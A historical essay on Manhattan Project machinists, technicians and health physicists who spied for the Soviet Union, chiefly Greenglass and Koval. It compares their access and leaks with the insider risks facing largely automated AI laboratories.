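# Machinists, technicians and facilities staff as espionage targets, from the Manhattan Project to automated AI laboratories

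## Why secret projects depend on workers outside the research staff

The Manhattan Project was the US Army program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Historians know of four people who passed secrets to the Soviet Union during the war from the project's weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall were physicists, while David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer were Army technicians. Greenglass worked as a machinist and Seborer in electronics.

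Of the four, only Fuchs held a senior post. Carr (2020), a historian at Los Alamos, reports in *Oscar Seborer* that wartime records there show Seborer arriving in December 1944 as a private first class with the title of Physics Laboratory Assistant. He ended the war as a technician fourth grade, roughly a sergeant, the same grade Greenglass held. The Nuclear Museum's *Espionage* (2014) describes Greenglass as a skilled machinist, but a laboratory count from January 1945 puts him among the "semi-skilled" men of his group. A fifth Soviet agent, George Koval, worked in radiation safety at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the project's uranium site, before the Army moved him to Dayton, Ohio.

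People tend to forget the technicians. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, an official history of how Los Alamos guarded its secrets, lists Fuchs and Hall as the wartime spies but leaves out the soldiers Greenglass and Seborer. All of them were what security specialists call insiders, people who use their authorized access to a place, system or secret to harm the organization that granted it. Greenglass, Seborer and Koval had that access because the project could not do without workers like them.

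### The Special Engineer Detachment

The Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the project, recorded in its personnel history that it had to recruit "from common laborers to Nobel Prize winners" in the middle of a national labor shortage. It borrowed electricians from their employers for ninety days at a time. When it ran short of machinists and toolmakers, the War Manpower Commission, the federal agency that allotted wartime labor, made other war industries give theirs up, over the employers' protests. One gap alone, according to NNSA's *The Army and the Origins of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025), came to some 2,500 electricians and put the construction schedules at two sites in danger. (NNSA is the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons today.)

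By 1943 most of the scientifically educated people still available to laboratories were young, and the draft was taking them. The Manhattan Project was often reluctant to ask a local draft board to spare a man because it could not tell the board what he was working on, as Seidel recounts in *Scientists in uniform*. It still processed more than 60,000 deferment actions in the end. A laboratory could also keep a technician by letting the Army draft him and then post him back in uniform. In February 1944 the War Department stopped deferring men under 22 who worked for the Army or its contractors, and a number of young civilian scientists returned to their own laboratories as soldiers.

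The Army set up the Special Engineer Detachment (SED) in May 1943 to supply the project with technically trained soldiers. Recruiters searched the Army's specialized training program, universities and a national roster of scientific personnel. Seidel counts nearly 475 SED men at Los Alamos by the end of 1943 and 1,823 by 1945, when the unit had over 3,000 across all the sites. About 29 percent had college degrees. Some worked beside the scientists, and Spivey (2025) notes in *Engineers behind the Manhattan Project* that others were mechanics, machinists and electronics technicians. At the height of the war effort, 42 percent of the Los Alamos workforce was in uniform.

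Greenglass, Seborer and Koval all joined the Manhattan Project through the Army's Special Engineer Detachment (SED). The Army chose Seborer for his training in electrical engineering (Carr and McGehee, 2021, *The fourth atomic spy*). In May 1945 two groups at the laboratory wrote memos competing for his time. Kenneth Bainbridge, who was directing the first test of the bomb, wanted him back by mid-June because he would be "extremely valuable".

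Nearly 500 soldiers of a second Army unit, the Provisional Engineer Detachment, ran the power and steam plants, staffed the garages and mess halls, and maintained the buildings and roads. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Army also used them as firefighters during the labor shortage to avoid recruiting more civilians and building houses for them. They built the facility where the laboratory cast containers for explosive charges, so a soldier with no scientific role could work every day at one of the more sensitive places on the site. None of the four known spies came from this unit, which is mildly reassuring about facilities staff, but historians identified one of the four, Seborer, only in 2019 and may have missed others.

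Haste also affected the background checks. Everyone on the project needed a security clearance, but its leaders decided early on to weigh the risk a person posed against the contribution that person could make, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, later said, "Speed of accomplishment was paramount." The best-known beneficiary of this policy was the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom Groves cleared in July 1943 despite his past Communist associations. *Security and the Manhattan Project* acknowledges that a project that hired thousands of people from every part of the country was likely to employ some potential spies, however good its clearance procedures were.

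### Who could know what

The project could not count on keeping every spy out, so it used compartmentalization to try to limit what any one spy could learn. Under the basic rules in the District's regulations, workers could have classified information only if they needed it for their jobs, and only as much as their jobs required. Supervisors were to organize employees into small teams and keep each team from inspecting or discussing the others' work. The Army applied the same approach well beyond offices and laboratories. It broke up the blueprints for its production plants so that no one could infer much from a single sheet, and told plant managers to split raw-material orders among several suppliers.

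Compartmentalization was hard to apply at Los Alamos. Its scientists were working on problems that nobody could fully list in advance, so a chemist could not know which of the metallurgists' results would matter. The official wartime history, Hawkins, Truslow and Smith's *Manhattan District History* (1961), treats free communication inside the laboratory as indispensable for that reason, and contrasts it with the normal military practice of subdividing information. In June 1943 Oppenheimer issued a memo on the subject, which Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, reads as an attempt to compromise between what the scientists wanted and what Groves wanted. Under the memo, anyone who could work more effectively with a written document could see it. By the Department of Energy's account, a group leader could open particular items to someone, while a division leader could give any cleared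 person general access by recommending it in writing. Oppenheimer did not regulate conversation, but he urged everyone to think before speaking.

The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium where people heard about one another's work. Groves complained that it involved too much discussion of the whole project, and Oppenheimer answered that it was good for morale. They agreed to admit the scientific staff but not the technicians.

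That compromise fairly represents the whole system. Members of the scientific staff had broad access, and everyone else had only the access their tasks required. Fuchs, a staff member, went to meetings that cut across the divisions and knew something of the work of every major part of the laboratory. Carr found no sign that Seborer was ever classed as staff, and without that status, policy would have limited him to the affairs of his own groups.

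Badge colors marked how much workers were allowed to know, though less neatly than the policy implied. The Nuclear Museum describes white badges for leading scientists, and red or blue ones for workers who received information only as they needed it. Spivey notes that some SED soldiers also had white badges, which let them into the most restricted areas. The Department of Energy's account lists a separate color for construction workers, clerks and junior technical people inside the Tech Area, the fenced core of the laboratory. A carpenter with that badge had no right to see documents but worked inside the fence, past the floodlights and military police.

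Documents were not always locked up. Nightly patrols collected about thirty a week that scientists had forgotten to put away. Safes could stay open during working hours as long as someone authorized to see the contents was watching them.

Even with better discipline, some workers would still have needed secret information to do their jobs. A machinist who makes a part needs its drawing, and a technician who tests a circuit has to know what the circuit should do. Compartmentalization keeps such workers from learning about the rest of the bomb, which is a real obstacle for a spy, but it cannot hide the parts they work on.

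Tighter rules could also slow the work. The physicist Richard Feynman supervised SED men who ran calculations on IBM punched-card machines, and the Army would not tell them what the numbers were for. Feynman persuaded Oppenheimer to get permission for a lecture explaining it. By Feynman's account, the men then worked very differently, staying on at night and inventing better procedures and several of the programs the group used. This is one man's recollection of one group, but it strongly suggests that secrecy had held their work back. The physicist Leo Szilard made a much larger claim to Congress after the war, that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. Szilard had fought the policy throughout, and his figure can't be tested, so it is best read as a sign of how strongly some scientists objected.

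### The parts of the implosion bomb

How much a technician could give away depended on which part of the bomb he worked near. Soviet agents got most of what they wanted from Los Alamos by learning about the implosion bomb, which the project tested in New Mexico in July 1945.

The implosion bomb had a plutonium core at its center. The core was initially subcritical, meaning that too many neutrons escaped from it for a nuclear chain reaction to grow. High explosive around the core squeezed it until it became supercritical and the reaction ran away. Ordinary charges would have squeezed it unevenly, because a blast spreads outward from the point where it starts. The designers therefore used charges called lenses, which bent the separate blast waves into a single wave closing in on the core from all sides, much as a glass lens bends light. Workers cast the lenses in molds, so the shape of the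 mold determined the shape of the lens.

The detonators that set off the lenses all had to fire together to compress the core evenly. An electrical detonating circuit controlled their timing. The last component was the initiator, a small device containing radioactive polonium. When the core was compressed, the initiator released a burst of neutrons to start the chain reaction.

Greenglass was on a team that made molds for the lenses. Seborer's group developed the firing circuits. Koval gained access to work on the initiator through his job at Dayton. None of them needed to understand the physics of the core to do his job or to have information to pass on.

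### The automated laboratory

Artificial intelligence raises the same issue, because AI developers are trying to hand their research over to AI systems. In this report, an automated laboratory is an AI developer in which AI systems do most of the research and people mainly run the buildings, hardware and security. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) treat a company nearing this point as a primary case to defend in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft set of protections against the most capable states. They expect that much of a leading model's value will then come from the research it does inside the company, more than from selling access to it, and that rival governments will have strong reasons to steal it.

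No developer had fully automated its AI research by late 2026. In *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on September 6, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI published a second post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on November 18. According to its figures, summarized in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), AI agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They did best at checking on training runs, succeeding 79 percent of the time, and failed three times in four at complex coding for inference, the work of running a finished model. People still set OpenAI's research priorities,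 judge which results to pursue and decide when to scale up or stop. Even among the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed in the months before September, more than half had needed a human to step in at least once.

A spy in an automated laboratory could try to steal model weights or algorithmic insights. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Nobody can memorize them. A trillion weights at one byte each fill a terabyte, which a thief has to send over a network or carry out on a drive. Algorithmic insights are the ideas and methods behind a model, which a person can remember and repeat to someone else. Thiergart and colleagues make the building rules for a protected site depend partly on this distinction, because a company worried only about its weights and encryption keys may need different precautions from one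 that also wants to keep its methods secret.

Atomic secrets were mostly closer to insights than to model weights. The shape of a mold could be drawn on a sheet of paper, but a country that received the drawing still had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which Carr considers arguably the hardest part of making a bomb. Someone who steals an AI model's weights has the finished model, and needs enough suitable computers and some skill to run it.

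Automation would also change where secret knowledge is kept and who has access to it. At Los Alamos the most valuable knowledge was in the heads of the scientific staff, which is why Fuchs could give away so much. In an automated laboratory much of it would be in files and in the AI systems themselves, and fewer people would have any reason to learn it. Most of the remaining employees would be data-center, hardware and security workers. They might understand very little about the model, but they would have physical access to the equipment, whatever their permissions on the computer system. Secrets might therefore still get out through these workers after the researchers are gone.

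## What a machinist could pass on

David Greenglass is the best documented of the technicians who spied at Los Alamos. He confessed in 1950 and testified for the prosecution in 1951. His Soviet contacts also wrote about him, under a cover name, in cables and files that historians can now read. His testimony supplies most of the detail but is the least reliable of these sources, because he was trying to keep his wife out of prison and later took part of it back.

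### Getting past the checks

Greenglass finished high school in New York in 1940 and enrolled at Brooklyn Polytechnic. He admitted at trial that he cut classes for most of a term and failed all eight courses, according to excerpts on Famous Trials, a website linked to the law school of the University of Missouri–Kansas City. He then studied at Pratt Institute for a semester and a half, getting good marks while working at night.

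Greenglass was also a Communist. FBI Studies (2014), a website on the bureau's history, reports that he joined the Young Communist League, the American party's youth wing, at sixteen, and suggests that a decent investigation might have found this. He lied on his security clearance report, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Greenglass, Soviet Spy, Dies at 92* (2014). The Army sent him to Oak Ridge in July 1944 and on to Los Alamos in August.

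The checks did catch other people. On 21 September 1944 the New York station of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, cabled Moscow about Greenglass's posting near Santa Fe. American codebreakers later read the cable, and NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, has published it. The station also reported in it that another Communist, cover name Volok, had just lost his job at an atomic plant because of his political past. Volok had been active in left-wing organizations, and presumably had more of a record to find than Greenglass, who had been a teenager in a neighborhood branch.

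Greenglass did little to hide his views once he arrived. Benjamin Bederson, who slept in the next bunk, remembered him as "always talking about Russia". William Spindel, another SED soldier, said Greenglass had tried to recruit him as a spy. Lilli Hornig, a chemist in the explosives division, saw only an irreverent kid from Brooklyn. These recollections date from long afterwards, and it is unclear whether anyone reported him at the time.

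### What Moscow asked for

Julius Rosenberg, a New York engineer who was already a Soviet agent, was married to Greenglass's sister Ethel. According to a KGB report transcribed in *Yellow Notebook No.1* (Vassiliev, 2007), Rosenberg recruited Greenglass's wife, Ruth, in November 1944 and coached her before she visited her husband in New Mexico. She returned with word that he was willing. The Wilson Center explains that Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, was allowed in the 1990s to take handwritten notes from the service's files but not to photocopy them, so the notebook is one man's transcription.

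Rosenberg knew too little about the subject to question his brother-in-law properly, so he asked for a Soviet officer to do it. Moscow refused on 21 December, reasoning that relatives could meet without attracting attention, and sent a list of questions instead. Moscow wanted to know the location of "Camp-2", its workshops and what each did, its power and communications, its buildings and its internal rules. It also wanted the names, jobs and living conditions of the workers Greenglass knew, with the politically sympathetic ones marked. The last question concerned work at Los Alamos, "40 miles from Camp-2", although the two were the same place.

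None of this required any knowledge of physics, and a guard or a cook could have answered much of it. Ruth Greenglass, whose testimony is also on Famous Trials, told the court that Rosenberg had asked her in November for a physical description of the site, the number of employees, some of the scientists' names, the security measures and the distance to Santa Fe and Albuquerque. The prosecution had no access to the KGB's files in 1951, so the resemblance between the two lists is decent evidence that she was telling the truth about this.

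She said she had warned her husband not to take papers or blueprints, ask obvious questions or join political discussions. Rosenberg had told her not to write anything down, so she carried the first information out of New Mexico in her memory. She remembered that the site was a former riding academy on top of a hill and that a guard at the entrance checked everyone, along with the names of Oppenheimer, Niels Bohr and George Kistiakowsky, the head of the explosives division.

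### Three deliveries

Greenglass came to New York on leave in January 1945 and said he gave Rosenberg a sketch of a mold for an explosive lens. He did not mention being paid for it. He also said that Rosenberg arranged for him to talk in a car with an unnamed Russian, who asked about the lenses. Moscow had ruled out such a meeting a few weeks earlier, so either the New York officers held it anyway or Greenglass's account is wrong on this point.

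During the same visit Rosenberg cut the side of a Jell-O box in two, gave one piece to Ruth and kept the other. Whoever came to collect the next delivery would carry the matching half. They first planned the meeting for a Denver movie theater and later moved it to Albuquerque, where Ruth was going to live.

In the first half of 1945 Greenglass also reported that work at the laboratory was running late. He had heard this from a colonel, who told the groups there that the Germans or Russians might use such bombs first if work did not speed up. The Army gave this talk to motivate the whole workforce, including machinists.

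The courier who came in June was Harry Gold, a chemist from Philadelphia. According to Time's *My Friend Yakovlev*, an account of Gold's testimony, he had orders to contact both Fuchs and Greenglass in New Mexico. Gold knocked at the Greenglasses' apartment after breakfast, said "Julius sent me," and produced his half of the box. Greenglass had nothing ready, so he asked Gold to return in the afternoon. Greenglass then drew the lens mold on ruled paper, sketched how it was set up in an experiment, and wrote a description of that experiment and a list of potential recruits.

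Gold came back at half past two and took the report in exchange for an envelope containing $500. The money came from Anatoly Yakovlev, Gold's Soviet handler. Ruth testified that she had thought of the spying as sharing scientific information, and that the money made her see it as "just C.O.D."

Greenglass was in New York again in September 1945, a month after the bombing of Japan. Rosenberg got him out of bed to ask what he had brought, and Greenglass said he had "a pretty good description of the atom bomb". Rosenberg gave him $200. Greenglass then drew a cross-section of the bomb and wrote about twelve pages, including explanations of the sketch and the names of scientists and more possible recruits. He and Ruth drove the papers to the Rosenbergs' apartment.

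The names of colleagues were useful in themselves, and Greenglass needed no technical knowledge to supply them. He was still doing so in 1948, when, according to Vassiliev's notes, he named four men he had known at Los Alamos and considered sympathetic, including Bederson, who had slept in the next bunk. Moscow gave all four cover names at once, which it could do without their knowledge.

### What a machinist learns from a part

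Greenglass worked in a machine shop called Theta, which took orders from the scientists running implosion experiments. Carr counts fifteen skilled soldiers in his group and seven semi-skilled ones, including Greenglass. His lower rating mattered little for espionage because the drawings came to him with the work.

Besides the shape of a mold, the machinist has to know the material and the tolerance, or how far the finished part may differ from the dimensions on the drawing. A strict tolerance suggests that the exact dimensions matter, since customers don't usually ask for precision they don't need. If the same customer keeps returning with altered versions, an observant machinist can see which features the experimenters are adjusting.

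The purpose of a part is harder to work out from the drawing, so Greenglass asked. When Emanuel Bloch, Julius Rosenberg's lawyer, wanted an example of his snooping, Greenglass described a scientist who needed the corners of a piece of material machined square so that he could lay out a lens on it. Greenglass would go over to the man's workplace and ask, "What is the idea?", and the scientist told him. Bloch suggested this had been a trick, and Greenglass answered that there was "nothing tricky about it". He was probably right. Scientists explain jobs to the people who make their equipment so that they get the right thing, and an innocent machinist would have asked the same question.

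His knowledge from this work was limited. He had never studied calculus, thermodynamics or nuclear physics. When asked what an isotope was, he gave a roughly correct answer and said he had picked it up "here and there". He could copy the curve of a mold without knowing the calculations behind it, and the shop didn't need the design of the plutonium core or the chemistry of the explosives. Carr credits him with knowing the shapes of the explosive charges and how to cast them, which is about what the job required.

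KGB headquarters came to a similar view. By 1948 Greenglass was a civilian, and the KGB hoped he might return to Los Alamos. That December, headquarters concluded that his limited education and specialty would keep him from any job where he could be an independent source.

His next job shows how much can depend on the drawings a machinist is given rather than on the machinist himself. In 1949 he became a night-shift mechanic at the Arma Corporation in Brooklyn, where he made components for a device that kept a moving tank's gun trained on its target. He received the designs each evening, and offered to bring a camera to work and copy all the blueprints. The New York station preferred that he draw the device from memory afterwards and let Rosenberg photograph the sketch, presumably because a sketch made at home was safer than a camera in a factory. The weapon was still in testing, and Moscow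 was very interested in it.

### How much the sketches gave away

The prosecution called Walter Koski, a physical chemist who had worked on implosion at Los Alamos from 1944, to explain why a machinist's sketches mattered. Koski had designed lens molds and taken his own sketches to the Theta shop. He had never handed any to Greenglass, but he agreed that Greenglass was in a position to see them. His testimony, also on Famous Trials, is the best evidence of what a knowledgeable reader could have learned from the drawings.

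Koski said that the rough sketch he saw was not quantitative but illustrated the important principle of combining explosives of suitable shape to produce a symmetrical wave that converged on the center. He knew of no textbook or journal that had covered the subject. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the bomb program, still kept the subject secret in 1951. It lifted the secrecy for the trial and intended to restore it afterwards.

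In a short cross-examination, Bloch got Koski to agree that the sketches left out the dimensions, including the diameter. Koski replied that the overall dimensions were unimportant and the relative ones mattered. When Bloch asked whether the sketches showed the relative dimensions, Koski said they did not.

A sketch of an explosive lens without its proportions gives a foreign designer the idea but leaves most of the work of shaping the lens undone. A lens combines a faster explosive with a slower one so that the detonation reaches every point of its inner surface at the same moment. If a path from the detonator crosses a distance *a* of fast explosive, which detonates at speed *u*, and a distance *b* of slow explosive, which detonates at speed *v*, the trip takes *a/u* + *b/v*, and that sum must be the same for every path. Doubling all the lengths doubles all the times, so the wave still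 arrives everywhere at once. If the boundary between the two explosives has the wrong curve, some parts of the wave arrive early.

The prosecutor, Irving Saypol, partly offset Koski's concessions to Bloch by asking whether an expert could use the exhibits to find out what was going on at Los Alamos. "One could," Koski said, agreeing to a broad claim in Saypol's words. Koski's more careful answer was that the sketches, together with Greenglass's descriptions, were enough to show someone familiar with the field what the principle was. That answer is consistent with all his concessions.

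Another weakness was that nobody in the courtroom had the papers Greenglass gave the Soviets. He had redrawn one lens sketch from memory in 1950 and another during the trial. Bloch objected, but the judge admitted them to help the jury visualize what Greenglass had handed over. Koski was therefore judging what Greenglass could draw five or six years later, when he might have forgotten details or improved the drawings with things he had learned since.

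The cross-section of the whole bomb got much less scrutiny. Bloch himself asked the judge to seal it, saying it might still help a foreign power. The judge cleared the spectators from the courtroom but let reporters stay, trusting them to be discreet. Bloch's request made the sketch seem important, which the defense might have done better to dispute.

Scientists disputed the sketch's accuracy in 1966, after lawyers for Morton Sobell, the Rosenbergs' co-defendant, got it unsealed. Time magazine asked whether it had ever been "substantially accurate". Philip Morrison, a physicist who had helped assemble the bomb, called it a caricature. Henry Linschitz, a chemist who had worked on the explosive lenses, thought it too incomplete and inaccurate to be useful to Soviet designers. Linschitz was another of the four men whose names Greenglass had given the KGB in 1948, although there is no sign that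 Linschitz knew this.

Their criticism is a strong argument against the idea that Greenglass handed over the bomb in a single drawing, roughly as the prosecution presented it, but a weaker one against the claim that he described some real parts of it. The Soviets also had his written pages, which the scientists could not read, and could compare his account with those of Fuchs and Hall.

### Sorting the evidence

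Decoded cables are the firmest evidence about Greenglass, but they mostly concern his recruitment. According to *Venona*, the U.S. Department of Defense's internal history of the American project that decoded them, the project translated 418 of the 860 messages that the KGB sent from New York to Moscow in 1944. It translated only 51 of the 1,199 sent in 1945, and half of those 51 date from January. The absence of a June or September delivery from the decoded cables is therefore no reason to doubt that it happened.

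Vassiliev's notes fill much of the gap. They record that Gold brought back material from both Fuchs and Greenglass on 11 June 1945, and that the reports from Greenglass, Fuchs and Hall all placed the first test in July. Greenglass had testified that he gave about a month's warning of the test. The notes also record that Greenglass passed materials through Rosenberg on 20 September. In his trial testimony, published on Famous Trials, Rosenberg denied ever asking Greenglass for such information or knowing of Los Alamos in December 1944. The cable of September 1944 and the KGB's account of how he coached Ruth make that denial very hard to believe.

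The KGB's inventory of what Greenglass supplied is harder to square with his testimony. It has four items:

- a four-page report on the laboratory, with a floor plan and five sketches of buildings;
- 33 pages on preparing a uranium bomb, with calculations and an electromagnetic method for obtaining uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction;
- material on the problem of obtaining uranium-235, with no page count;
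- a 22-page description of the atomic bomb.

The first item fits the questions that Moscow sent in December 1944. The last may well be the September report, though Greenglass remembered writing about twelve pages. The 33-page item, which someone in Moscow marked "highly valuable", is harder to explain, because a man in the lens shop had no need for calculations or for methods of separating uranium. The electromagnetic process ran at Oak Ridge, but Greenglass had spent only a few weeks there. He may have repeated what friends told him, or a clerk may have filed another agent's papers under his name. The notes do not show where the material came from. They also never mention a lens mold, and Greenglass's own account is the only evidence of what the lens sketches contained.

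Greenglass was an unreliable witness on at least one point. He told the jury that in September 1945 he had watched his sister Ethel type up his notes, and his wife, Ruth, said the same. Their testimony helped convict Ethel, who died in the electric chair with her husband in June 1953. Greenglass received fifteen years, and Ruth never faced charges. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he later said that he did not remember who had typed the notes, that it might have been Ruth, and that he had implicated his sister to protect his wife and children. In testimony made public in 2015, he had not specifically mentioned Ethel in connection with delivering the secrets.

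Greenglass retracted his account of Ethel's part, but not of his own deliveries. Ethel did know something about the spying. In the September 1944 cable, the New York station told Moscow that she and her husband had both recommended Ruth. Recommending Ruth was a much smaller role than typing the description of a bomb.

### Taking the object itself

Greenglass relied on memory for everything he sold about the bomb, so his sketches could leave out anything he had forgotten or never noticed. Stealing the device itself avoids this problem. Greenglass testified that Rosenberg had boasted of stealing a proximity fuze, a small radio device that detonates a shell when it senses that the target is close, so the gunner does not need a direct hit. Rosenberg was an inspector for the Army Signal Corps, and his work took him to the Emerson Radio plant that made the fuzes. According to Greenglass, Rosenberg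 said he had carried one out in the briefcase he used to bring his lunch.

This testimony was secondhand and came from a witness with reasons to please the prosecution. But Alexander Feklisov, the KGB officer who met Rosenberg in New York, later described in his memoirs how he received the fuze. Rosenberg's job as an inspector explains much of how he got it. He handled finished products to look for faults, so he could handle a fuze without anyone wondering why.

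Soviet engineers could take a working fuze apart, measure every component and find out what it was made of. This would give them the relative dimensions that Koski said were missing from the lens sketches, and Rosenberg did not have to understand any of them. In that respect, his theft was more like copying a file of model weights than like Greenglass's sketching.

Greenglass took objects too. In 1948 Rosenberg told his Soviet contact that Greenglass, his brother-in-law, had kept a small amount of plutonium in a lead box for quite some time, until Rosenberg told him to throw it in the river. That December the KGB sent Moscow a sample of uranium-238 that Greenglass had supplied. The sample had little value as material, because uranium-238 is the common form of the metal and cannot sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, but it shows that a machinist could take uranium from the laboratory and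 keep it for years. When American agents asked Greenglass about missing uranium at the end of January 1950, he said that everyone who worked at the laboratory had seen some and that he had never taken any.

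## What a safety officer and an electronics technician could see

Greenglass could wait at his bench for the scientists to bring him their drawings. Some other service workers had to go where the work was, which took them through parts of the project that the Army was trying to keep separate. One was George Koval, an agent of the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service, who checked for radiation at Oak Ridge and then at a plant in Dayton, Ohio. Oscar Seborer, an electronics technician at Los Alamos, mostly worked on one component, as Greenglass did.

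The evidence about both men is thinner than the evidence about Greenglass. Neither confessed or stood trial, and both had left the United States before the FBI learned they were spies.

### A job that crossed compartments

Health physics was the Manhattan Project's name for radiation safety. The name was chosen partly for secrecy and partly because most of the people doing the work were physicists, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Health Physics & Nuclear Medicine During the Manhattan Project* (2017). The first group formed at the University of Chicago and then moved to Oak Ridge, where it gave workers film badges that recorded their exposure and wrote rules of behavior to reduce it.

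James Schoke, an SED man from Chicago, designed radiation detectors and traveled around the project teaching people to use them. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *James A. Schoke's Interview* (2014), he described the work of health physicists. They looked for radiation that could hurt people, which might come from dust on a table or chair, or through the wall of a sealed box in which someone was handling material with rubber gloves. They then cleaned up the contamination or found someone who could. The job required access to more than one building, because contamination could turn up in any room where people worked with radioactive material.

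Polonium, the main product at Dayton, made the checks especially important. The Dayton volume of the *Manhattan District History* describes how readily polonium spread around a laboratory. It was virtually impossible to work with it without taking some into the body, and the safety limits were estimated by analogy, not from experiments. Managers therefore had good reason to want constant checks, and little reason to keep the person doing them out of the most dangerous rooms.

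Maintaining the detectors was another reason to move around. Schoke said that "instrument people in general had more access than some others" because there were instruments all over the place. He and his colleagues were supposed to know only what they needed to know, but he said it "didn't quite work out that way" for his group, which serviced equipment for so many kinds of work that its members never knew where they would go next.

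How much Koval could see at Oak Ridge is uncertain. Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* reports that, according to FBI files, his post gave him top-secret clearance. It also quotes Arnold Kramish, a fellow soldier who worked in another Oak Ridge laboratory, as saying that Koval was among the very few people with access to the whole program. Schoke guessed that Koval had access only to the X-10 reactor and the chemical plants that processed its uranium. Schoke's interviewer mentioned that Oak Ridge veterans were surprised to hear that Koval had a vehicle to drive between sites. Schoke had to wait for the Army to send a car and usually a military driver. Kramish may have taken Koval's freedom of movement for complete access. Top-secret clearance alone would not have given him that access, since workers were still supposed to see only what their jobs required.

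### How a Soviet agent got the job

Koval grew up in Sioux City, Iowa, the son of a Communist carpenter who took the family to the Soviet Union in 1932. He graduated from the Mendeleev Institute of Chemical Technology in Moscow in 1939. The GRU recruited him, gave him the cover name Delmar and sent him back to the United States. He told Kramish decades later that he had arrived in San Francisco in October 1940 on a small tanker and walked out through the control point with the captain and the captain's wife and daughter.

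According to Kramish, Koval became deputy head of the GRU's New York station, which operated behind an electrical supply firm called Raven. Vladimir Lota, a Russian historian who published a book on the GRU and the atomic bomb in 2002, writes that Koval's handlers wanted him to steal information about chemical weapons and thought military service would get in the way. Raven got him a one-year deferment starting in February 1942. The Army drafted him when it ran out in February 1943.

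Koval scored 152 on the Army's classification test, according to The Dayton Jewish Observer's *The Soviet spy who stole atomic secrets in Dayton*, and the Army sent him to City College in New York to study electrical engineering. His classmates noticed that he never seemed to do homework, but they didn't know he already had a degree. Early in 1944 the Army closed the training program and sent most of its students to the infantry, but picked Koval, Kramish and about a dozen others from City College for the SED. Koval reached Oak Ridge in August 1944 and transferred to Dayton on 27 June 1945, where he stayed until January 1946.

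Robert Norris, a historian of the Manhattan Project, concluded that neither the Soviets nor anyone else could have planned Koval's assignment to the atomic project, and called it "just a lucky hit for the GRU". Koval's deferment strongly supports that view, because the GRU had tried to keep him out of the Army, which later assigned him to the project.

Koval's assignment was only partly luck. The Army was searching its ranks for men with technical ability, and he had two and a half years of engineering at the University of Iowa as well as the Moscow degree he was hiding. That background made him much more likely than an ordinary draftee to end up in some secret laboratory, but the GRU could not choose which one or arrange for him to work in radiation safety. John Earl Haynes, a historian of Soviet espionage, calls him a trained "penetration agent", which fairly describes his preparation,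 but the GRU seems to have trained him for a different target.

### What Koval reported

The FBI investigated Koval in the mid-1950s, after he sailed for France in October 1948 and did not come back. Its files run to more than a thousand pages, mostly interviews with people who knew him. They are good evidence about his background and clearance but contain no conclusion about what he did as a spy, so every specific claim about his reports comes from Russian sources or from reasoning about what he could have seen.

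Lota writes that Koval was responsible for tracking Oak Ridge's polonium, and that he sent Moscow information about its production through a contact code-named Clyde. He also reported that the polonium was going to Los Alamos. David Holloway, a historian of the nuclear arms race, thinks this helped the Soviets connect the two sites, since Koval knew that polonium from Oak Ridge "played some role in the development of the bomb".

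In the American account, workers put bismuth metal in the Oak Ridge reactor, and later in one at Hanford, Washington, where neutrons turned a little of it into polonium. The chemical company Monsanto then extracted the polonium at Dayton and delivered it to Los Alamos. Lota's version leaves out the Dayton stage. He may have been simplifying, or Koval may not have known about Dayton until he was sent there. Koval's two postings put him at successive stages of the supply line, so he saw more of it than most of the people who worked on it.

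Accounts also differ on his contacts. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's profile of Koval, he reported from Oak Ridge to someone called "Farraday" and dealt with Clyde only from Dayton. The profile also makes the most precise claim about anything he sent: on 13 February 1946 the GRU received a report from him that included a brief description of how polonium was manufactured.

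That date is plausible, since Koval had left Dayton the month before. The plant's procedure from September 1945 had twelve steps. Workers removed the bismuth from its cans, dissolved it, separated out the polonium in several stages and plated it onto foil. Five of the steps were assays, which measured the amount or purity of the polonium. Someone who looked after radiation detectors had a natural reason to be near at least some of the assays, and a trained chemist could have understood the steps in between. This is an inference from the job, as no American witness described seeing Koval on the production line.

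Koval's own instruments measured polonium too. Schoke trained him to maintain chambers that counted alpha particles, the radiation polonium gives off. Technicians put a sample on a thin platinum disk between two metal plates, counted the pulses, and subtracted the background, the count the chamber gave with no sample in it. Polonium kept getting onto the plates, so Koval had to clean them with sandpaper. Schoke had collected sandpaper from every manufacturer to find one with too little radioactivity to spoil the readings.

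Schoke doubted that Koval had learned anything useful from him. Koval was supposed to replace faulty chambers and send them back to Chicago, so he had no reason to study the circuits, and opening a chamber might have attracted attention. But the GRU may have cared more about the readings than about the instruments. Each polonium atom gives off one alpha particle as it decays, so the number of atoms in a sample can be calculated from the count.

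Production figures would have been valuable because polonium does not keep. Half of any quantity of the isotope that Dayton made is gone after about 138 days. If a plant delivers a constant amount *P* each month, the stock stops growing once decay removes polonium as fast as the plant adds it, which happens when the stock is

*S* = *P* × (138 days ÷ ln 2) ≈ 6.5 months of output.

A foreign analyst who knew the monthly output, and who had learned from another source how much went into one bomb, could estimate how many bombs the United States could keep ready to use. Monsanto therefore left the output figures out of its secret history of the Dayton work and put them in a top-secret supplement in the Area Manager's office. If Lota is right about what Koval sent, it included these figures.

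Russian officials later claimed more than this. In November 2007, when President Vladimir Putin posthumously made Koval a Hero of the Russian Federation, the Defense Ministry newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* reported that the initiator in the first Soviet bomb had been "prepared to the 'recipe'" he supplied. *Smithsonian Magazine* writes that the initiator went into production at Dayton, which suggests how he could have got the recipe.

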